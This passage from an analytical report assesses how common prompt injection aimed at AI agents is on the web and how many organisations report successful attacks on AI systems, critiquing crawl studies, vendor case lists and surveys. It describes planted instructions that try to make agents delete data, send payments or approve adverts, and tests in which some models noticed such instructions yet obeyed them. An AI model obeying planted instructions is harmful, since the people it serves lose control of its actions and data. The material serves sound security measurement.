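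The count may also include some mistakes, because the team checked the largest group of matches least. It accepted every match in an HTTP header, the technical information that a server sends along with a page, without reviewing it individually. Headers account for at least 5,408 of the Common Crawl instances, or 45%. Assuming that these matches were genuine is reasonable, since such phrases would rarely appear in a header by accident.

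### Where the instructions sat and what they asked for

The following shares describe Khodayari and colleagues' full collection of 15,387 instances and don't necessarily hold for the web as a whole. About 51% of instances were in headers, 47% in the pages themselves and 2% in files such as site maps. Visitors couldn't see 70% of the instances because browsers don't display headers, comments in a page's code or data meant for search engines. Another 18% were hidden with tricks such as tiny letters or white text on a white background. Only 236 instances, or 1.5%, were plainly visible when the team checked.

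Most of the hidden instructions were copied from others. The team sorted the instances into 363 templates, 54 of which cover 95% of the collection. One template, which tells the reader to repeat a fixed phrase endlessly, appears on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. An X-LLM header appears on 1,017. These are probably the same servers, so half of all affected hosts may come from one operator or one copied configuration.

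The team also labelled each instance by its apparent aim. An instance can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent aim | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% |
| Override instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
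| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The paper classes disruption as offensive, but a site owner who wants to spoil the data of an uninvited AI company may see it as self-defence. Within that category, 157 instances contained destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Even if all of these and the 13 attempts at theft had come from Common Crawl, they would amount to about one per seven million URLs.

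Planted instructions often stay up for a long time. Of the pages with earlier copies in the Internet Archive, 93% already contained an instruction three months before the October 2025 snapshot, and 66% did a year before. But this sample over-represents long-lasting instructions, because it leaves out pages that gained and lost one during the year. When the team revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements had disappeared, some of them with expired job adverts.

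### Google's 32% rise

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results in April 2026. It first searched for common phrases, then had its Gemini model judge whether each match looked out of place in the document, and finally had people review the results. The matches included harmless pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. One site contained text meant to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

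Google classed a smaller group as malicious because the text contained instructions for an AI system to steal data or delete files. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. But Google reports a relative increase of 32% in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

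Google did not publish the number of malicious cases in either month, or the number of pages it searched. The increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. A count of 25 can easily vary by five or more by chance, so an increase of eight would be weak evidence of any change. An increase of 8,000 would be too large to be chance, but it could still come from a few owners adding the same line to every page of their sites.

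The 32% rise could also reflect larger snapshots. If Google counted cases rather than cases per million pages, growth in the archive from 2.2 to 2.9 billion pages would have raised the count by 32% even if the instructions were no more common. Google scanned several snapshots but gives only the overall change, so readers can't check whether the rise was steady. Its conclusion that attackers are becoming more interested is plausible, but the 32% is little evidence for it without the counts.

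A newer scan covers only HTTP headers. Signals Corps, which sells security for AI agents, examined 217 million server responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers contained messages for AI agents, but only 30 attempts at prompt injection (Andrews, 2026, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*). IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* adds that the responses came from Common Crawl's 2026-39 snapshot and that one of the finds belonged to a research honeypot.

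Signals Corps found 30 attempts in 217 million responses, or 0.14 per million. A year earlier, Khodayari and colleagues found at least 4.5 header instances per million URLs, but they counted every affected page, whereas Signals Corps apparently counted sites. The earlier header instances came from at most 179 hosts, or 0.15 per million URLs, which is nearly the same as the Signals Corps rate. The comparison is rough, because the number of sites in a crawl doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pages, but it doesn't support either a rise or a fall.

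### Twelve cases and ten cases

Security companies have also published collections of cases. In March 2026, Unit 42 listed twelve from its own telemetry, including a page meant to make an AI agent buy running shoes and another meant to get a favourable review of a spa. Outside that list, it describes a fraudulent advert for "military glasses" containing 24 separate attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it.

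Unit 42 gives percentages for the attackers' aims but no totals. The three most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), data destruction (14.2%) and bypassing content moderation (9.5%). These percentages almost exactly match six, three and two cases out of 21, so they may be based on very few cases, though much larger totals would also fit.

The telemetry and the crawl also differ on how often instructions are visible. Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's telemetry, at 37.8%, while Khodayari and colleagues found that only 1.5% of the instructions in their crawl were plainly visible. Both figures could be right, because the teams used different sources and may have searched for different things, but neither describes planted instructions in general.

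Unit 42 rates severity by the action the hidden text is meant to trigger, because it has little information about which attacks work. An instruction to delete an AI agent's database is therefore rated "critical", even if no agent with a database ever reads it. Unit 42 describes indirect prompt injection as "actively weaponized", but it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed AI system that checks adverts.

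*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written by Sewani for the security company Forcepoint, describes ten cases found with four search phrases. One of them, a page with instructions for agents to send $5,000 by PayPal, is also among Unit 42's twelve, so the two lists contain 21 different cases. Sewani doesn't report how many pages Forcepoint searched.

Some of Sewani's labels make the cases sound worse than they are. One case labelled "attribution hijacking" is a site that tells AI systems to credit its author and to mention cows repeatedly. Another page asks for an API key (a password for a software service) but also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag". Hacking puzzles usually call their hidden answer "the flag", so the page may be an exercise rather than an attempt at theft.

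Sewani concludes that in every case an agent reads the page and "a real-world action executes". His evidence is the pages' code, which can't show that any agent read it, let alone obeyed it. He also takes shared templates as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse but wrote that their data do not show coordination. Site owners can copy a joke or a protest from each other without coordinating.

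Both companies sell products that block such pages. Later reports describe more cases but do not give a better count. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found sites using hidden text to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### From a planted instruction to harm

Headlines often merge four quantities: how many hidden instructions are on the web, how many are malicious, how many an AI agent reads, and how many it obeys with harmful results. Crawls count the instructions and roughly estimate how many are malicious, but researchers need tests or records of what agents did to learn how many are read and obeyed.

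An agent may visit a page without its model receiving the planted text. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI systems. The software that extracted the page's text passed on four of them, including white text on a white background, and dropped the other two, a code comment and an image description. This was one page and one person's set-up, but headers, which made up half of the large collection, are also harmless to any application that doesn't pass them to its model.

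Khodayari and colleagues tested what happens when a model receives a page containing a planted instruction. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. People checked all 5,200 results.

| Page format | Instruction followed | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
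| Snapshot of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Some models failed to answer when given long pages of code, so they couldn't obey the instructions in them. Excluding those failures raises the rate to only about 1.4% for HTML and 0.3% for full responses, so they don't explain why models obeyed more often in plain text. The team thinks the code shows the model that a sentence was hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like any other sentence.

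The 3.9% may even understate the rate for instructions that the model saw. Converting a page to plain text removes headers and usually comments, so some of the 100 instructions probably never reached the model in that format. Khodayari and colleagues don't give a separate rate for those that did.

Across all models and formats, the models followed the planted instructions in 81 of 5,200 cases, or 1.6%. Small models had the highest rate, at 4.2% overall and 8% in plain text. The two closed models, one of them GPT-5.4, followed 0.6%. In six cases a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway, for instance by switching to German. The models had no tools, so they could not have moved money or deleted anything, and an agent that can act might behave differently. The contest attackers described earlier, who could refine their text against the agent, succeeded in up to 8.5%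 of tries.

These figures allow a rough estimate. *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* uses the example of a company whose agents fetch 20,000 random pages a day. At 8 affected pages per million, the agents would fetch an affected page about every six days. If they obeyed 1.6% of the instructions, they would obey one about every 13 months, and the result would most likely be nonsense rather than theft. However, the true prevalence may be much higher, and a company's agents don't choose pages at random.

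Some press coverage presented attempted attacks as successful ones. AI News (2026) reported that public web pages "are actively hijacking enterprise AI agents" and attributed the warning to Google's researchers. Google had described attempts that would manipulate an AI system "if successful", and had reported no hijacked agents. The article's main example, in which a recruiter's agent emails out the staff directory, is an invented scenario.

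Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* called the 32% increase a "sharp uptick", but also reported that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Kovacs's article in SecurityWeek stayed closer to the research, describing attempts planted on websites and listing the pranks alongside the attacks.

### Why a rare page can still matter

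A low share of web pages with planted text is reassuring only if agents read pages at random. A single popular page can reach more agents than a million obscure ones, and an attacker can also send a page directly to an agent. Advertisers submit their pages for review, so the seller of the "military glasses" didn't need an AI reviewer to find the advert by chance. Similarly, a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV sends it directly to the employer's screening software. The share of all web pages with planted text is almost irrelevant to the risk these systems face.

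Agents also look in predictable places, such as llms.txt, a file in which some software companies give AI agents instructions for using their products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*, the security firm Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 references to software packages that were missing, misnamed or otherwise out of date. Pandex put harmless test programs where such references pointed, and an agent ran one within four minutes.

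The files contained only outdated directions, with no hidden or hostile text, so this was not a prompt injection. A search for suspicious phrases would have found nothing wrong. Signals Corps' own scan of llms.txt files from 113,457 sites found two injection attempts. The four minutes show how quickly agents can reach a well-placed trap, but they do not measure how many such traps criminals have set.

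Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of planted instructions among the 10,000 most popular domains than among obscure ones, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites should encounter fewer. The exceptions were job listings and shopping, where rates were raised even on some popular sites and where agents might make decisions or spend money.

Public crawls also miss emails, private documents, internal company pages and most social media. Google left social media for a separate study. Email may be the most important gap, because anyone can send a message to an assistant that reads its user's inbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. Recipients saw an ordinary-looking email with a password-protected attachment, while hidden text could make an assistant present the email as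 legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

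## Surveys and incident records: how many organisations report a successful attack

Web crawls and decoy servers can't show what happened inside a company, so researchers also ask companies directly. In surveys published since 2024, the share of organisations reporting an attack on, or a breach of, their AI systems ranges from 13% to 77%.

Most of these figures come from three companies. IBM, which sells security software and services, publishes a yearly study of data breaches. Its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (IBM, 2025) was the first edition to cover the security of AI systems, and the newest edition came out in July (IBM, 2026). Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed security leaders in spring 2025 (Gartner, 2025). HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI models, has published a survey every year since 2024 (HiddenLayer, 2024–2026).

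| Survey | Who answered | Period | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach | March 2024 to February 2025 | A security incident on an AI model or application that resulted in a breach | 13% |
| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach | March 2025 to February 2026 | A breach targeting AI models or applications | 21% |
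| Gartner, 2025 | 302 cybersecurity leaders | Previous 12 months | An attack on AI applications through the prompt | 32% |
| Gartner, 2025 | The same | Previous 12 months | An attack on the infrastructure of generative AI applications | 29% |
| HiddenLayer, 2024 | 150 IT security and data science leaders | Previous year | Breaches to their AI | 77% |
| HiddenLayer, 2025 | 250 IT leaders | 2024 | Knowing that they had an AI breach, or knowing whether they had one | 74% |
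| HiddenLayer, 2026 | 250 IT and security leaders | Previous 12 months | Not knowing whether they had an AI breach | 31% |

The descriptions paraphrase how each company presents its result. None of the three prints the exact question next to it.

### A sample made up of breached organisations

IBM's 13% is the share of breached organisations, not of all organisations. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, recruits organisations that have recently had a data breach and interviews people who know about it. It held 3,470 interviews for the 2025 edition. IBM sponsors the study, analyses the data and publishes the results. The 2026 edition also covers only breached organisations, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive.

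The report makes clear that the 13% is a share of organisations that had suffered a breach, but the headline of the press release from IBM (2025) gives it as a share of "organizations" without mentioning the breaches.

To see how much this matters, imagine 1,000 organisations, 20% of which suffer a data breach in a year. The 20% is invented, because IBM's study can't show how common breaches are. If 13% of the breached organisations report an AI-related breach, the share of all organisations is:

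0.20 × 0.13 = 0.026

If 200 of 1,000 organisations suffered a breach, IBM's 13% would amount to 26 organisations, or 2.6% of the total, rather than the 130 a reader of the headline would expect. The other 800 add nothing to the count because IBM includes an AI incident only if it resulted in a breach. If 5% of organisations suffered a breach, the share would be 0.65%, and if half did, it would be 6.5%. Another 8% of IBM's organisations weren't sure whether their breach involved an AI security incident. If all of their breaches did, the 2.6% would rise to 4.2%.

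Even a correct figure for all organisations would cover only some successful attacks. IBM defines a data breach as an event that potentially puts confidential records at risk. It left out very small and very large breaches, and those in the 2025 edition involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records. An attacker who tricks a shop's chatbot into revealing another customer's order has succeeded, but has exposed only one record, far too few for the study to count. An attacker who uses a company's model for free may expose no records.

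IBM acknowledges other limits of the sample. It chose organisations by judgement rather than at random, so it warns that margins of error don't apply. It didn't check whether organisations that declined to take part differ from those that agreed. It also believes the sample leans towards organisations with mature privacy or security programmes. Such organisations may suffer fewer breaches of their AI systems, but they may also notice more of them, so it is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the 13%.

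IBM's breakdown by cause rests on small numbers, because 13% of 600 organisations is only 78. Of the 78, 30% reported supply-chain compromise, meaning compromised apps, plug-ins or connections to other software. This was the most common cause, at about 23 organisations. Another 17%, or about 13 organisations, reported prompt injection.

About 19 organisations (24%) reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data from its answers. This is more than reported prompt injection, which is surprising because prompt injection takes far less skill. Victims may also find model inversion hard to recognise, because the attacker's questions can look like ordinary use. The interviewees included chief executives and heads of finance as well as security staff, and some may have picked from a list of technical terms without being able to tell the attacks apart.

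IBM also appears to have miscalculated one of the report's main findings, that AI incidents led to "broad data compromise" in 60% of cases. The figure appears to be the sum of two percentages in the detailed results: 31% of the affected organisations reported unauthorised access to sensitive data, and 29% reported a loss of data integrity. But organisations could choose both answers, so the share with at least one of the two problems could be anywhere from 31% to 60%.

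### From 13% to 21% in a year

IBM puts the share at "more than 20%" in its press release for the 2026 edition. The law firm Baker Donelson gives the exact figure as 21% in its summary, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

IBM recruits different organisations every year, matching them on characteristics such as industry and size rather than sampling at random. If both samples had been random, a rise of eight percentage points would be too large to attribute to chance. The published method also doesn't ensure that the two groups used AI to the same extent. The share can rise as more companies adopt AI, even if each application is as safe as before, because a company that builds its first AI application in 2025 gives attackers a new target.

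IBM may also have counted more kinds of incident in 2026. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines an AI-related breach as an attack on AI models or applications. Yet the two most common causes, at 27% each, were cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads and compromised connections, applications or plug-ins. Misconfiguration wasn't among the five causes in the 2025 results. If organisations with only that problem would have answered "no" a year earlier, they could account for up to 5.7 points (0.27 × 21) of the eight-point rise.

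The share of breached organisations that report an AI-related breach can also rise while the share of all organisations barely changes. In the invented example, 20% of organisations suffered a breach and 13% of those had one involving AI, which is 2.6% of all organisations. If 12% suffered a breach the following year and 21% of those had one involving AI, the share of all organisations would be 2.5%. The rise from 13% to 21% would then reflect a drop in other breaches.

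In 2026, IBM gave more prominence to a different number, that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice. This number does not measure attacks on AI systems. In the trade press, *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (Security Management, 2026) wrongly reported that the average breach now costs $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. In IBM's release, $6 million is the average for AI-enabled breaches and $4.99 million is the 2026 average for all breaches.

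### Leaks by staff and flaws at suppliers

An employee who pastes a customer list into an unapproved chatbot may leak it without any attacker. IBM asks separately about such "shadow AI", meaning AI that staff use without their employer's approval. In 2025 it asked whether organisations had experienced "a security incident involving shadow AI", and 20% said yes while 11% weren't sure. The share reporting an incident was 43% in 2026.

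The question also covers incidents that didn't involve an attack. Adding its result to the 13% for approved AI systems could count some organisations twice, because one organisation can report both kinds of incident. The share of organisations with at least one kind in 2025 could be anywhere from 20% to 33%.

The 13%, by contrast, includes organisations breached through suppliers' flaws. Besides the supply-chain category, 29% of the affected organisations said the AI system involved was an online service run by an outside vendor. Such an organisation may have made no mistake beyond its choice of vendor. Counting them is reasonable in a study of what breaches cost their victims, but it means one flaw at one supplier can produce many "AI breaches".

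### "Experienced an attack"

Gartner's 32% looks like the better estimate for organisations in general because its respondents did not have to have suffered a breach, but it may include failed attacks. Gartner counts organisations that "experienced" an attack and doesn't specify whether the attack had to succeed, so a failed attempt to manipulate a chatbot could count. If failed attempts count, a company that reads its logs will report more attacks than one that doesn't, however well its defences work.

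The results from IBM and Gartner could therefore both be true of the same organisations. Suppose that 320 of the 1,000 organisations in the example notice someone attacking an AI application through its prompt. Sixty of these attacks succeed, and 26 of the successes lead to a data breach. The organisations can then truthfully report:

- 32%, if the question is whether they experienced an attack
- 6%, if it is whether an attack succeeded
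- 2.6%, if it is whether an attack led to a data breach
- 13%, if it is the last question again but put only to the 200 organisations that had a breach.

Gartner's 32% and 29% also can't be added together, because some respondents may have reported both kinds of attack. The share reporting at least one could be anywhere from 32% to 61%. With 302 respondents, each percentage would have a margin of error of about five points even in a random sample, so the survey can't show which kind is more common. Gartner says the respondents came from North America, Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but not how it recruited them. It sells advice to security leaders, so it has some interest in alarming results, though less than a vendor of AI protection has.

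### HiddenLayer's 74%

HiddenLayer's percentages are the highest and the hardest to interpret. In its first survey, 77% of companies reported identifying breaches to their AI in the past year. In its second, published in 2025, HiddenLayer reported 74% and described this as an increase from 67% the year before. However, it had published 77% the year before, which would make the change a decrease.

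The wording of the 74% figure is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. According to the press release, 74% of organisations "report definitely knowing they had an AI breach". But according to the report it announces, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2025* (2025), 74% of IT leaders definitely know *if* they had one. That would include leaders whose companies checked their systems and found no breach. On this reading, the 74% measures how many IT leaders are sure whether they had a breach, and the share that had one could be anything up to 74%.

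The 2026 result makes this reading more likely. HiddenLayer reported that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had had a breach, so 69% did know. That is close to the 67% and 74% from the earlier years, which would make sense if the company had asked the same question each year. The 2026 press release gives no percentage for organisations that had a breach. The 77% from the first year still doesn't fit, because any organisation that has identified a breach knows it had one, so the share who knew that year should have been at least 77%, not 67%.

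HiddenLayer also gives two sizes for its 2026 sample. Its press release mentions 250 IT and security leaders, while the download page for *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) advertises research from more than 500 security professionals. The larger number may include people who contributed in some other way.

HiddenLayer uses a broad definition of an AI breach. In both 2025 (45%) and 2026 (35%), respondents most often named malware hidden in models or code from public repositories as the source. In 2025, 33% traced breaches to chatbots and 21% to third-party applications. A data scientist who downloads an infected model may lose the contents of a laptop without anyone attacking the company's AI applications. HiddenLayer sells a scanner for infected models, so it benefits from counting these cases.

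Other vendors' surveys also report high percentages. FusionAuth, which sells login management software, found that 65% of its respondents had a confirmed "AI identity-related security incident" within a year and another 23% had a near miss, according to *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* (2026). Such an incident could be a stolen password for an AI tool, so the survey uses a third definition, and the 65% neither supports nor contradicts HiddenLayer's results.

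### One breach among 1,689 models

A high percentage of organisations can go with a very low risk for each system. The companies in HiddenLayer's first survey had an average of 1,689 AI models in production. If a company with that many models has a 77% chance of at least one breach in a year, and the models are equally exposed and independent, the chance for each model is:

1 − 0.23^(1/1,689) = 0.0009

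That is about one model in 1,100. This is only a rough guide, because a few companies with very large numbers of models probably skew the average. But it shows why large organisations will nearly always report more incidents than small ones.

Gartner (2026) also estimates that 3% of companies' generative AI applications had at least one major security incident in 2025, and predicts that the share will reach 15% by 2029. The 3% doesn't contradict the 32% from Gartner's survey, because a company may have several applications. A company with ten, each with an independent 3% risk, would have a 26% chance of at least one major incident. The closeness of 26% to 32% proves nothing, though, because the estimate and the survey concern different events.

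### What reaches the public record

Surveys are anonymous, so respondents can admit to things they would not announce. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 53% said they had withheld a report of a breach for fear of a backlash, up from 45% who had kept quiet about an AI-related breach the year before. If the 53% is a share of all respondents, more than half had a breach to conceal, but if it is a share of only those with a breach, it doesn't show how common breaches are. Either way, public records of AI incidents omit many breaches.

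There are three main collections, and each gets its cases differently:

| Collection | Where cases come from | Who checks them | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit | Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a news report | Editors review submissions before publication | Descriptions of incidents and the reports behind them |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation | Software collects news articles | Mostly automated classification | Events grouped from press coverage |
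| AI Incident Sharing, run by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation | Affected organisations submit cases in confidence | MITRE, which removes identifying details | Little, because MITRE shares the cases with participants |

None of these collections was designed to measure how often attacks succeed. The first two cover harm from AI in general, including car crashes, deepfake fraud and bad medical advice. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms, and its editors check that each submission fits their criteria but don't investigate it forensically. MITRE also publishes case studies of attacks on AI systems, but these include both attacks by criminals and demonstrations by researchers, so their total isn't a count of victims.

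A news report may not contain the information needed to tell an attack from a malfunction. In 2023 a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website deliberately manipulated its chatbot into agreeing to sell him a new Chevrolet for a dollar. Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim a discount after his flight, and he relied on this error in good faith. A short summary might say of either case only that a chatbot promised a customer a deal the company didn't offer.

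A growing number of entries is weak evidence that attacks are increasing. If 100 attacks succeed each year and journalists report 10 of them in the first year and 20 in the second, the number of entries doubles while the number of attacks stays the same. Press interest in AI has grown, editors can add old cases when they learn of them, and better software can find more articles. The OECD's monitor is especially sensitive to press coverage because it is built from news reports.

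### One theft, hundreds of victims

The theft of data through Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, is among the best-documented attacks involving a deployed AI application. Drift's owner, Salesloft, had connected it to customers' accounts at Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025 intruders used stolen access tokens, which programs use like passwords to connect to each other, to copy data from those accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

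An incident database could reasonably list this breach as one event, while each of the 700 organisations could truthfully report in a survey that it was breached through a compromised AI application. Counting any of them as a victim of prompt injection would be wrong, because nobody needed to trick Drift's language model.

Investigators could reconstruct the timing unusually well, but the attack could reasonably be said to have taken five months, five days or three minutes, depending on which part is timed. The intruders had access to Salesloft's code repositories from March 2025, about five months before the thefts, which Google dated to between 8 and 18 August. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reported in its own timeline that the intruders first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and copied the text of its support cases on 17 August, in just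 over three minutes.

Records of attacks through the prompt are usually much less detailed. The car dealer's case became known through screenshots, which show that the successful attempt took only a couple of messages, but not how long the visitor spent or how many other attempts failed. Telemetry such as Pillar Security's could in principle supply those details, though it also has selection problems.

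### Reporting duties and known denominators

A legal duty to report incidents would help most if regulators also knew how many systems or companies it covered. They could then calculate the number of reports per system or company, which no voluntary database allows.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to providing the data needed to calculate a rate of successful attacks. Once its rules for high-risk AI take effect, providers will have to register most such systems in an EU database, which would supply the denominator, and report serious incidents to the authorities. But a "serious incident" means severe harm, such as a death, a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights, whether an attacker or a malfunction caused it. Regulators would need to record the cause of each incident to count the successful attacks. An ordinary shop's chatbot usually isn't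 a high-risk system, so neither the database nor the incident reports would include it.

California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027. The number of developers is small and fairly easy to establish, so readers will be able to work out a rate per developer. However, the law counts the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, and it doesn't cover companies that only build applications on someone else's model. Thousands of prompt injections could therefore succeed in a year with no reported incidents.
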